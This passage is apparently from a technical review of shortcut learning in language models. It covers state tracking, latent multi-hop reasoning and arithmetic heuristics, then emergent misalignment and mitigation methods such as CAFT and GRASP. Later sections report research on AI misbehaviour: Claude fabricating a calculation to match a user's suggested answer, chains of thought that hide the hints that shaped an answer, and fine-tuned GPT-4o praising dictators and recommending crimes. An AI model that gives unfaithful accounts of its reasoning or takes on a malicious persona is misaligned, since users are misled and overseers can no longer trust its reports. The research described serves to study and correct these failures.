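These theorems show which solutions exist but not which ones training finds, so Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 moves. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs at some depth got more than 99% of states right on new sequences. Rearranging five objects took the most layers, with a best accuracy of 28% at six layers and 99% at thirteen. Training was also unreliable. On the light-switch task with eight layers, the best run reached 99.7%, but the median was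 84.9%.

Liu and colleagues looked inside only a few models. In one task, a walker moves left or right along a corridor and stays put when it meets a wall. Two layers are enough for a corridor of any length, because a model can find the last time the walker was at a wall and add up the steps since then. In a trained four-layer model, some attention heads attended to the moments when the walker was at a wall and ignored everything earlier. They don't claim that their other models follow the methods in the proofs.

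### Unusual counts and longer sequences

The learned solutions were brittle. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on the light-switch task with sequences of 40 inputs, each with an even chance of being a press. Accuracy dropped sharply when they made presses much rarer or more common, even though the rule and sequence length stayed the same. It also dropped on longer sequences. An LSTM, which updates its state after every input, stayed perfectly accurate in all these tests.

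The likely reason is that the transformer counts the presses and has learned which totals are odd. In training, totals near 20 are common and totals near 35 almost never occur, so the model has little chance to learn that 35 is odd. As this explanation predicts, accuracy was lower for totals that were rare in training. A partly learned computational shortcut can therefore also be a shortcut in the ordinary sense, since the model fails here because it relies on the total, which the intended computation never uses.

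*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness on sequence lengths seen in training. The transformers seemed to learn a separate solution for each length, so training on one length helped little with another and sometimes did harm. Recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, shared what they learned across lengths and usually needed much less data.

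Liu and colleagues fixed the light-switch model by having it write down the state after every input and by biasing its attention towards recent tokens. Writing alone might not have been enough, because a model can fail to use what it has written and go on counting. With both changes, the transformer stayed accurate on unusual totals and longer sequences, but it now took one step per input, so it was slower than a computational shortcut. A compromise is to repeat part of the network in a loop. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that this helped much more on longer sequences than making an ordinary transformer larger, though accuracy still fell towards chance on much longer ones.

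### Two mechanisms for the same task

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes to track rearrangements of three or five objects. Each training sequence had 100 moves, and the target was the arrangement after every move. The models learned one of two mechanisms. The *associative* mechanism combines neighbouring moves in rounds, as in the example above. The *parity-associative* mechanism first uses parity to rule out half of the arrangements, then uses a similar series of rounds to find the right one among the rest.

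The parity of a move is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise. Moving the first cup to the end takes two swaps, so it is even. Counting 1 for an odd move and 0 for an even one, the four moves above give

1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3

which is odd. The final arrangement must then be one that takes an odd number of swaps to reach from ABC. There are three of these, BAC, ACB and CBA, and the right answer, BAC, is among them. The order of the moves doesn't matter for this step, so a model can do it in a few layers, just as it can count presses of a switch. Li and colleagues call parity a heuristic, but a correct count never rules out the right answer.

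To tell the mechanisms apart, they worked out what results probing and activation patching should give for each possible method. If a model updated the arrangement one move at a time, the share of arrangements that a probe could read would rise linearly with depth. If it combined moves in rounds, the share would roughly double at each layer. In all the models, the share rose roughly exponentially. In some of them, a second probe could also read the parity in early layers, well before the full arrangement could be read. At about the second layer of such a model, a probe for the arrangement of three objects gave the right answer a probability of about one third, as expected if the activations held no information about the arrangement except its parity.

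For the patching test, Li and colleagues used pairs of sequences that differed only in the first move. While the model ran on one sequence, they replaced its activations at one layer, for the first few positions, with those from the other sequence, and checked whether the answer changed to match. In deeper layers they had to copy a longer stretch, because information about the first move had already passed to later positions. The required length grew exponentially with depth, as expected if the model combines moves in rounds. In the parity models, copying in a middle region restored part of the answer but not its parity, which the model had already computed in earlier layers.

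The two tests always sorted the models the same way. Attention patterns matched this sorting, since the parity models had early heads that attended mostly to odd moves and the associative models had none. Li and colleagues found no sign of a model that updated the arrangement move by move. They also found none that handled three objects entirely in a constant number of layers, although that is possible. However, they point out that a model could match these patterns without following the corresponding method exactly. They also did not work out how the parity models compute the rest of the answer.

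### Which mechanism a model learns

Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, then got sharply worse. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity models did. The parity models started getting the arrangement wrong while they still got the parity right, so the second step was the weak part.

Chance played a large role in which mechanism a model learned. Sometimes two runs learned different mechanisms when only the order of the training data differed. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity mechanisms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the parity mechanism if they started from scratch. Model size made little difference.

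Li and colleagues could steer which mechanism a model learned by training it on an intermediate task first. Models first trained to predict only whether the arrangement was odd or even went on to learn the parity mechanism. This worked even for Pythia models that had already been trained on text and would otherwise have tended towards the associative mechanism. To steer the other way, they first trained new models to predict the next move in artificial documents, where each document had a few topics and each topic favoured certain moves. These models always learned the associative mechanism. Documents of random moves had no effect, so the extra training alone was not the cause. The experiments do not show why topics should discourage parity. Starting with short sequences, on which parity might be less useful, did not help discourage it. Two of five GPT-2 models trained this way learned the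 associative mechanism and three learned the parity one.

### Models that stop at parity

A model can also learn only the parity step. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained smaller transformers, mostly with four layers, on many kinds of rearrangement. After a short stretch of exact tracking, the models usually identified the right group of arrangements and guessed evenly within it. Accuracy settled near 1/3 with three objects, where each parity group has three arrangements, and near 1/12 with four objects, where each has twelve. Shuffling the earlier moves hardly changed the predictions.

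Zhang and Li proved that, for sequences of at least three moves, a model that ignores order can be certain only of properties such as parity. With random moves, its best possible accuracy falls towards that of guessing at random among the arrangements that share those properties as the sequence grows. Even after much longer training, of five million updates, a model for four objects tracked the exact arrangement for only nine moves. Beyond the 16th move, it got the parity right 99.7% of the time but chose the right arrangement among those with the same parity only 8.3% of the time. Like the model that stalled on multiplication, it had learned a partial solution rather than a shortcut.

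Models trained on ordinary text seem to track changes in yet another way. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of boxes whose contents changed, such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and asked what one box contained. In CodeLlama-13B, a probe at the end of the question predicted with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object mentioned in the text was in that box. A probe for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30%. The model apparently gathers the relevant information when it processes the question, instead of updating all the boxes along the way.

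This method is flawed because, when the text says that someone removes an object from a box, the model marks the object in a way that makes it a less likely answer for every box, not just the one it left. Tang and colleagues used this finding to predict new kinds of error, confirmed them in tests, and partly fixed them by cancelling the mark. They suspect that naming the objects in the text makes step-by-step tracking less necessary than in the permutation task.

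### A rule withheld from training

All these models saw every kind of move during training. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, March 2026) tested whether a transformer can infer part of a rule that its training never shows directly. The first task used a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. This rule, called XOR, has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray chose one entry and removed the training loss wherever its pattern occurred.

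Guessing from similar patterns gives the wrong answer. If the withheld pattern is 101, the correct result is 0, but the patterns that differ from it in one cell, 001, 111 and 100, all give 1. However, training provides indirect evidence of the correct result, because the model had to predict four steps in a row, and a wrong value for 101 at one step leads to errors at later steps, where the loss still applies.

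After 50 passes through the data, a two-layer transformer had recovered the withheld entry in only 8 of 80 runs. Gray then trained for 220 passes on the six patterns that had failed completely, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. In two fully successful models, a probe read the XOR result with 57% accuracy after the first layer, close to chance, and 98% after the second. The neighbours' values were already partly readable after the first layer. These results suggest that the first layer gathers the neighbours' values and the second applies the rule.

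The second task used chains of two operations on whole numbers from 0 to 63. The model had to identify both operations from a worked example and then apply them to a new number. Seven operations gave 49 ordered pairs, and Gray withheld each pair in turn and trained on the other 48. Accuracy on the withheld pair averaged 41.8%, ranging from 9.2% to 73.2%. XOR followed by OR was the easiest, while a right shift followed by XOR reached only 28.2%.

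A right shift drops the last binary digit, so 6 (110) and 7 (111) both become 3 (11). Gray argues that such *lossy* operations leave weaker evidence about the withheld pair, because different inputs give the same result. The model can then fit the training examples with an approximate rule that fails on the withheld pair, and such a rule would be a shortcut.

This is plausible, but Gray did not isolate the effect of lossiness, and lossiness can't explain all the differences. A left shift also loses a digit in this task, yet AND followed by a left shift reached 55.3%. The hardest pairs included closely related operations such as NAND and NOR, which are hard to tell apart using the examples because they give similar results.

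The models were 88% to 94% accurate on the pairs they saw in training, whichever pair Gray withheld. Testing only on those pairs would therefore have given almost no indication of which models had inferred the missing combination.

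## Multi-step questions answered without the steps

Gray's models had to combine two operations, and language models similarly have to combine facts, often without writing out the steps in between. The intended way to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" is to first identify the state, Texas, and then recall its capital, Austin, as a person would. A model could instead have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which appear together in many texts.

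Both routes give Austin, but they would give different answers if one of the facts changed. If someone edited a model to treat Houston as the capital of Texas, the two-step route would give Houston, while the direct association would still give Austin.

Associations can also mislead without any editing. If asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could guess the United States simply because she is an American actor. That guess is correct, since she was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games. The same guess would be wrong for Macaulay Culkin, an American actor born in 1980, when the Soviet Union was the host.

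### Both routes in one model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with the method that revealed two paths for addition in the same model. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals. Together, these features promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas.

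The researchers then intervened on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features promoting capitals hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features promoting capitals, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most direct test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones. Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

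The swap is strong evidence that the Texas step can determine the answer. It doesn't show how much the direct association normally contributes, because the researchers set the suppressed features to negative multiples of their original values, far outside their usual range. They also selected this example from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *ADAG* (2026) reports that researchers have found circuitry very similar to Claude's two-step route in the open model Llama 3.1 8B.

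### How often models take both steps

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two steps across many kinds of question. One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the intermediate answer is Stevie Wonder. They tested whether a description of Stevie Wonder made the model recall him internally more strongly than a description of someone else did. They then tested whether stronger recall led the model to use its stored information about his mother better.

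For some kinds of question, more than 80% of prompts showed both effects. On average, the evidence was strong for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes later studies that found a similar weakness, in which models often retrieve the right intermediate answer but don't use it in their later layers.

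A fair test of two-step recall has to leave out questions that a model can answer from part of the wording, like the one about Johansson. Invented facts make the test stricter, because no text outside the experiment could have taught the model the combined answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, if a model learns that an invented person comes from Texas, it can't have memorised the answer to a question about the capital of that person's home state, so it has to use Texas as an intermediate step to answer reliably.

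These results show that models can take both steps. The failure with two invented facts is harder to interpret, because a model may store facts from a short period of extra training differently from facts that appeared in many different texts.

The ability seems to develop late. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), every model could give a person's birth year with at least 99.1% accuracy when one step was enough. When they had to find the year through a second person whom the prompt did not name, most were close to random guessing. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage.

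The largest commercial models do much better. By late 2025, the best of them could answer many two-step questions and some three-step ones without writing anything first. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could answer some four- or five-step questions, though it failed on others.

### Chains of sums in a fixed order

With real facts, it is hard to know which combinations a model has already seen. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, used arithmetic instead. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as

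a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c = ?

Each equation after the first uses the result of an earlier one. The intended computation is to find a = 8, then b = 5, then c = 9. The model had to answer without first writing a or b. All results wrapped around at 23, as on a clock with 23 hours, so that every number was a single token. The training problems had one to five steps. To stop the model from looking up memorised intermediate results, the researchers removed test problems that began with the same series of calculations as a training problem.

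In the first experiment, the equations always came in the order of the calculation. The model got 100% of new problems right at the lengths it had trained on, 99% with six steps and nearly 90% with seven.

To find out how, Lin and colleagues changed the first number in a problem and patched activations from that run into the original one, a small block at a time. The effect of each block was

PE = (L − L′) / L

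where L is the logit of the right answer before patching and L′ is the logit afterwards. The largest effects were at the end of each equation, and they moved to deeper layers from one equation to the next. This is the pattern to expect if the model finishes one equation and passes the result to the next.

That test shows where information travels but not what it is. The model might be carrying all the numbers along and adding them up at the end. So the researchers took the problem

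a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d

in which d is 15, and changed its first two equations in two ways. With a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10, d is still 15. With a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 4, it is 9. If the model passes on only the value of d, patching beyond the second equation should matter only when d has changed. The results fitted this prediction. The effect faded after the second equation when d stayed the same, and remained strong when d was different.

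A further test limited how far back each token could attend. Each equation took up six tokens. With a six-token window, the model could no longer solve the problems, but accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous equation.

The model therefore calculates step by step, but it has probably still learned a shortcut. When the equations come in a fixed order, the variable in each one always stands for the result just computed. Lin and colleagues point out that the model can use the latest result without checking the variable's name. This gives the right answer throughout the training data but would fail if the equations came in another order.

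### Chains of sums in a varied order

In the second experiment, the researchers shuffled the equations in the training problems, so the model had to work out which result each equation needed. Accuracy on five-step problems was now only 37% to 43%. It depended on how many equations subtracted a variable, as in b = 3 − a, instead of a number, as in b = a − 3. The order of the equations in the test made little difference.

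When no equation subtracts a variable, a model can ignore the variables and add up the numbers with the signs in front of them:

6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9

This works in any order. But if the second equation is b = 3 − a, the right calculation is

4 + 3 − (6 + 2) = −1

which is 22 on the 23-hour clock. The 6 and the 2 still have plus signs in their own equation, but the model now has to subtract them. Each equation that subtracts a variable reverses the signs of all the numbers earlier in the chain. To get the signs right, a model has to know which equations come later in the calculation, and in a shuffled problem it can learn that only by following the variables.

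These are the results for shuffled five-step problems (accuracy in %), where guessing would get about 4% right:

| Model | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained from scratch | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Medium, first trained on text | 100 | 90 | 83 | 35 | 8 |
| The same, with twice the problem templates | 100 | 97 | 92 | 70 | 26 |
| The same, with 500,000 five-step templates | 100 | 100 | 95 | 81 | 44 |
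| Qwen2.5-1.5B, first trained on text | 100 | 89 | 81 | 74 | 61 |

The model trained from scratch was too inaccurate for a useful analysis of its activations, so Lin and colleagues used three-step problems to examine the version of GPT-2 Medium in the second row. When an equation added a variable or subtracted a number, patching had an effect only at the numbers and at the position where the model answers. When an equation subtracted a variable, patching at the variable also had an effect. The model seems to use the variables only when it can't solve the problem without them.

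This supports the explanation, but it also shows that the model does more than add up signed numbers. A model that did only that would fail almost every problem with a subtracted variable, yet even the GPT-2 trained from scratch solved 73% to 83% of the three-step problems that contained one.

The rule is also a heuristic rather than a shortcut in the strict sense, because it doesn't fit the training data. A quarter of the equations after the first subtract a variable, so only 0.75⁴, or 32%, of five-step training problems have no such equation. The model learned the part of the task that a simple rule could handle, and it may have memorised some of the remaining training examples. A model trained on every possible order of the equations quickly overfitted.

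Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in four large models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when they told the models to answer directly. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variable to about 30% with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. This suggests that GPT-4o used the same heuristic, but the experiment measured only outputs. Newer models have since replaced all four.

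### What the sums suggest about training data

The two experiments used the same kinds of equation and differed only in the order of the equations. When the order was fixed, the model learned to calculate in steps but didn't need to track the variables. Varying the order made tracking necessary, but the model then didn't learn to calculate reliably, so variety alone wasn't enough to produce the intended computation. In early trials, the researchers increased the number of orders per template from one to all possible orders, which enlarged the training set from 202,000 examples to 7.6 million but didn't necessarily improve the results.

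The mix of problems also affects accuracy. The chance that all four later equations of a five-step problem subtract a variable is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. The original set of 25,000 templates therefore has about 100 of this kind, a set of 50,000 has about 200, and a set of 500,000 has about 2,000. Accuracy on these problems was 8% with the original set, 26% with 50,000 templates and 44% with 500,000.

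More data raised accuracy substantially, from near chance to 44%, though Lin and colleagues describe the benefit as slight and limited to the problem lengths in the training set, and conclude that the underlying flaw remains. The rise suggests that a designer should make the problems that defeat the heuristic common in the training data, instead of waiting for them to turn up in a larger random sample, but Lin and colleagues did not test this. Rarity can't fully explain the failures, because 42% of five-step problems have exactly one subtracted variable, and the GPT-2 trained from scratch still got no more than 20% of those right.

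### When the written steps come from the answer

A model that is allowed to write out its steps has a much easier task. Once it has written "b = 18", it has only one equation left to solve. However, the written steps can misrepresent how the model reached its answer, as Claude's textbook account of addition does.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded when asked to multiply cos(23423) by 5. Claude can't compute this cosine directly. When the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4, Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, meaning Claude had divided 4 by 5 and presented the result as the cosine.

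When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, Claude's response moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's steps consistently led to the new answer. In a similar problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Claude can compute, it gave the correct answer regardless of the suggestion.

The intended computation was to find the cosine and multiply. Working backwards gives the same final answer only when the user is right. The interventions are good evidence for this mechanism in this prompt, but they don't explain why Claude used the suggestion at all, because the graphs don't show what makes an attention head attend to a particular token. Lindsey and colleagues also chose the prompt with a clear idea of what they would find, which is easier than checking a model for an unknown fault.

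Tests of outputs suggest that such omissions were common in early reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In April 2025, Anthropic reported adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When the hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. The questions were easy enough that the models didn't need to write out their reasoning, and Anthropic notes that harder tasks might make it more difficult for a model to leave out what influenced its answer. Later Claude models follow wrong hints less often. The measured rates also depend heavily on which person or model judges whether the written reasoning relies on the hint.

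### The dispute over mathematical reasoning

In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about points in a plane. A model that produces such a proof can hardly be relying on a crude rule like adding up signed numbers. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* described how researchers still disagree about what its written reasoning contributes.

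Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts that the models work but doubts the usual explanation. In one experiment, Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. In another study, 30% to 60% of the written steps in several open models had little causal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the text helps a model retrieve something useful from its training, much as mumbling can jog a person's memory, whether or not the words describe a valid argument.

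Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a person would, and that its published chain of thought shows this. OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, so outside researchers can't remove or replace the original steps to see which ones mattered. Bubeck also dismisses well-known negative results from Apple as a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. All the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures found in smaller open models may not carry over to the newest systems.

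In the chains of sums, the heuristic that ruined the small GPT-2's results did much less damage in models that had first trained on text, and training on more problems reduced the damage further. A fault in a small model is therefore worth testing for in a larger one, but it isn't evidence that the larger one has it. Results on direct answers are also a poor guide to what a model can do when it writes out the steps. Each token it writes becomes an input for the next, so it can carry out far more steps in sequence than its layers allow in a single pass.

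Mathematics is also unusual because people can check a result without knowing how it was found. A correct proof contains the reasons for its conclusion, even if the model found it in a strange way. A diagnosis like those of the X-ray classifiers gives no reasons. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says people need right answers for the right reasons if they are to trust these systems where they can't verify the results. Tal Linzen, who worked on the HANS test of sentence classifiers, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

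Success on a hard proof doesn't show whether a model skips the intermediate steps on other tasks. Reading a model's written steps may also become less informative as models improve. A model that can combine four or five facts without writing can leave out more of a long argument than a model that can combine only two, which has to write out most of it.

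## Fine-tuned chat models that pick up a persona along with the task

*Fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a small dataset, can also change how the model behaves on other tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. Afterwards, the model praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

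In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide because Betley and colleagues had picked the eight questions for the interesting behaviour they produced.

A control experiment presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the misbehaviour disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the misbehaviour did not arise with secure code either. The flawed code alone therefore did not cause it, and the intention behind the code seemed to matter. This result may not hold for every model. When Nadaf repeated the control experiment on a model with 14 billion parameters, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on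 the educational version.

Writing insecure code is an undesirable task that can stand in for a useful one whose training data have an unwanted property. The intended computation is then for the model to write insecure code when asked for code and to answer everything else as it did before fine-tuning.

### A persona that fits every example

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) interprets emergent misalignment as a shortcut. A language model wrote the insecure training code under instructions to hide the flaws, as a malicious programmer would. Every example therefore combines the task with a malicious *persona*, or character. Nothing in the training data separates the two, just as nothing separates cow from grass in a set of pictures where every cow stands on grass.

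They describe a model's answers as a mixture over personas:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, persona) · P(persona | question)

Suppose a helpful persona gives a harmful answer to a question 0.1% of the time and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. If the malicious persona has a probability of 0.1%, about 0.15% of answers are harmful. If fine-tuning raises that probability to 40%, about 20% of answers are harmful. Training on the educational version would instead make a teacher's persona more likely, which does no harm on other questions.

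Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, explain why training would favour the persona. A model has already learned many characters from ordinary text, some of them malicious. Making a malicious one more active raises the probability of the flawed answers, which lowers the loss.

They looked for such characters inside GPT-4o by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and comparing activations before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activations rose most on a set of test questions, then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations. The feature that most effectively made the original model misaligned responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, and subtracting its direction suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution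 of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination.

This is good causal evidence that persona-like features can control the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning changed only those features, because different training sets activated different combinations of features and no single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour.

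### How far the comparison with classifiers goes

The rules "answer as a malicious assistant" and "write insecure code when asked for code" lead to the same answers on the training data but different answers elsewhere, so the first is a shortcut in the usual sense. But the fine-tuned chat model learns the persona along with its task, whereas the horse classifier used the copyright tag in place of the horse. The persona is also harder to see than the tag, because it is a property of the answers the model learns to imitate, and no one can crop it out of the input.

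Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account. They measured how far each test question was from the training questions in the original model's activations, and found that fine-tuned models misbehaved less on more distant questions. The average rank correlation was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Averaging over groups of up to 20 questions and choosing the best layer probably strengthened this correlation, but the original models showed almost no such trend (−0.07), and models that were only instructed to be evil showed none.

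The format of the training data also affected misalignment. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. They also did not find a single misalignment direction shared by all the models. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

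These results rule out a single evil character that takes over equally on every question. They fit the formula above, in which the probability of a persona depends on the question and can be higher for questions like those in training. They also fit a simpler version of the shortcut explanation, in which the model learns a rule that is too broad and applies it to similar inputs.

BERT learned to match words early and the intended rule later, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found that models became misaligned after they had nearly mastered writing insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before its answers became measurably worse than those of a copy trained on secure code. Only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned in both of their runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore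 think that emergent misalignment results from training for too long and that stopping early mostly avoids it.

A persona could be present before it shows in the answers. When only 5% of the training data was bad, Wang and colleagues measured no misaligned answers, but the feature for dubious characters was already clearly more active.

### Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning

If fine-tuning strengthens an unwanted concept, one remedy is to make the concept unavailable while the model learns. Casademunt and colleagues introduced *Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (CAFT) in 2025 to do this. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure:

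1. Fine-tune the model normally, run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same texts, and subtract one set of activations from the other.
2. Split the differences into directions, using either sparse autoencoder features or principal components, the directions along which the differences vary most.
3. Have a person or a language model read the texts that activate each direction most and judge whether it represents the unwanted concept.
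4. Fine-tune the original model again, removing the rejected directions from the residual stream at a few layers:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rejected directions. If Q has the single column (1, 0) and h is (5, 2), then h′ is (0, 2). The removal applies both when the model computes its answer and when training computes the gradient, so the model has to learn the task without those directions. After training, the developer switches the removal off.

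As with SHIFT, the method requires someone to recognise the unwanted concept but doesn't require training examples that contradict it. Casademunt and colleagues tested it on emergent misalignment in two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. Schreiber and Goldstein put the reduction in misalignment at about tenfold, and note that the sparse autoencoder version needs a trained autoencoder and human interpretation for every model.

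Later tests by other groups were less favourable to CAFT. Riché and colleagues trained models on data with both a wanted trait, such as answering in French, and an unwanted one, such as giving dangerous sports advice. On average over nine such set-ups, CAFT was worse than the best methods at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one, though the uncertainty was large. They had also changed CAFT's first step, taking the activation differences from a model trained only on the unwanted trait. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested CAFT on the biases that other narrow datasets leave in a model's activations. CAFT reduced these biases modestly, and substantial bias remained in every model. That test removed the first five difference directions without having anyone judge them.

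### Finding the shared attribute from the weights

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues designed *GRASP* (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns) for cases where nobody knows what the unwanted concept is. It starts from an ordinary fine-tune with *LoRA*, which keeps the model's weight matrices fixed and learns a small correction ΔW to each. Each correction is roughly proportional to the sum of the gradients from all the training examples.

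Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, strongest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This is the *singular value decomposition*. Each pattern responds to one input direction v and writes to one output direction u, with strength σ.

Suppose that each of 6,000 examples pushes the weights by 1 unit towards the malicious persona and by 1 unit towards its own kind of security flaw, and that there are 100 equally common kinds with separate directions. The pushes towards the persona add up to 6,000, while those towards each kind of flaw add up to only 60. The leading pattern, u₁v₁ᵀ, is then the persona.

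The argument rests on three assumptions. The shared attribute must push every example's gradient in the same direction, the task must be varied enough to spread over many directions, and the push from the attribute must be much stronger than the average push from the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues defend the last one by saying that the pretrained model doesn't expect code to come from a malicious programmer, so learning that association takes a large change. Under these assumptions they prove that

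|u₁·u_S| · |v₁·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2m / (a√r) − (a term that shrinks as 1/√N)

where u_S and v_S are the attribute's true directions, a is its average push, m is the overall size of the average task push, r is the number of directions the task spreads over and N is the number of examples. A value of 1 on the left means a perfect match. In the example, a = 1, r = 100 and m = 0.1 (100 separate parts of 0.01 each), so the match is at least 0.98, less the last term.

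A developer can't use the theorem to check whether its assumptions hold. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets where the assumptions seemed plausible, and checked that one pattern dominated. In their medical experiment, the first pattern was on average 2.3 times as strong as the second. But any property common to all the examples could produce a dominant pattern, including one the developer wants, such as answering in French. The researchers recommend inspecting the leading directions before removing them, which requires some of the human judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

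### Projecting the gradient

GRASP then discards the first fine-tune, keeps only u and v for each weight matrix, and trains again from the original model. At every step it replaces the gradient g with

g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. Take u = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, 0). The matrix uvᵀ has the rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0). If g has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), then

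⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2

and subtracting twice uvᵀ leaves the rows (0.8, 1) and (−0.6, 3). The new gradient has no component along uvᵀ, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the second column, which has nothing to do with v, is unchanged.

The optimiser rescales gradients before applying them, so a little of the removed pattern can return. This effect was small in the medical model, where the leading pattern's average share of the size of ΔW fell from 0.72 to 0.015.

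### Three experiments

The first experiment used a 32-billion-parameter coding model and the insecure code. The researchers asked eight general questions 100 times each and counted the coherent answers that were misaligned. They measured the task by how often the model wrote vulnerable code on new programming requests, which the original model already did 39.9% of the time. (All figures are in %.)

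| Method | Misaligned answers | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT with sparse autoencoders | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Projected gradient, direction from labelled answers, 1 pass through the data | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| The same, 2 passes | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0 | 92.3 |

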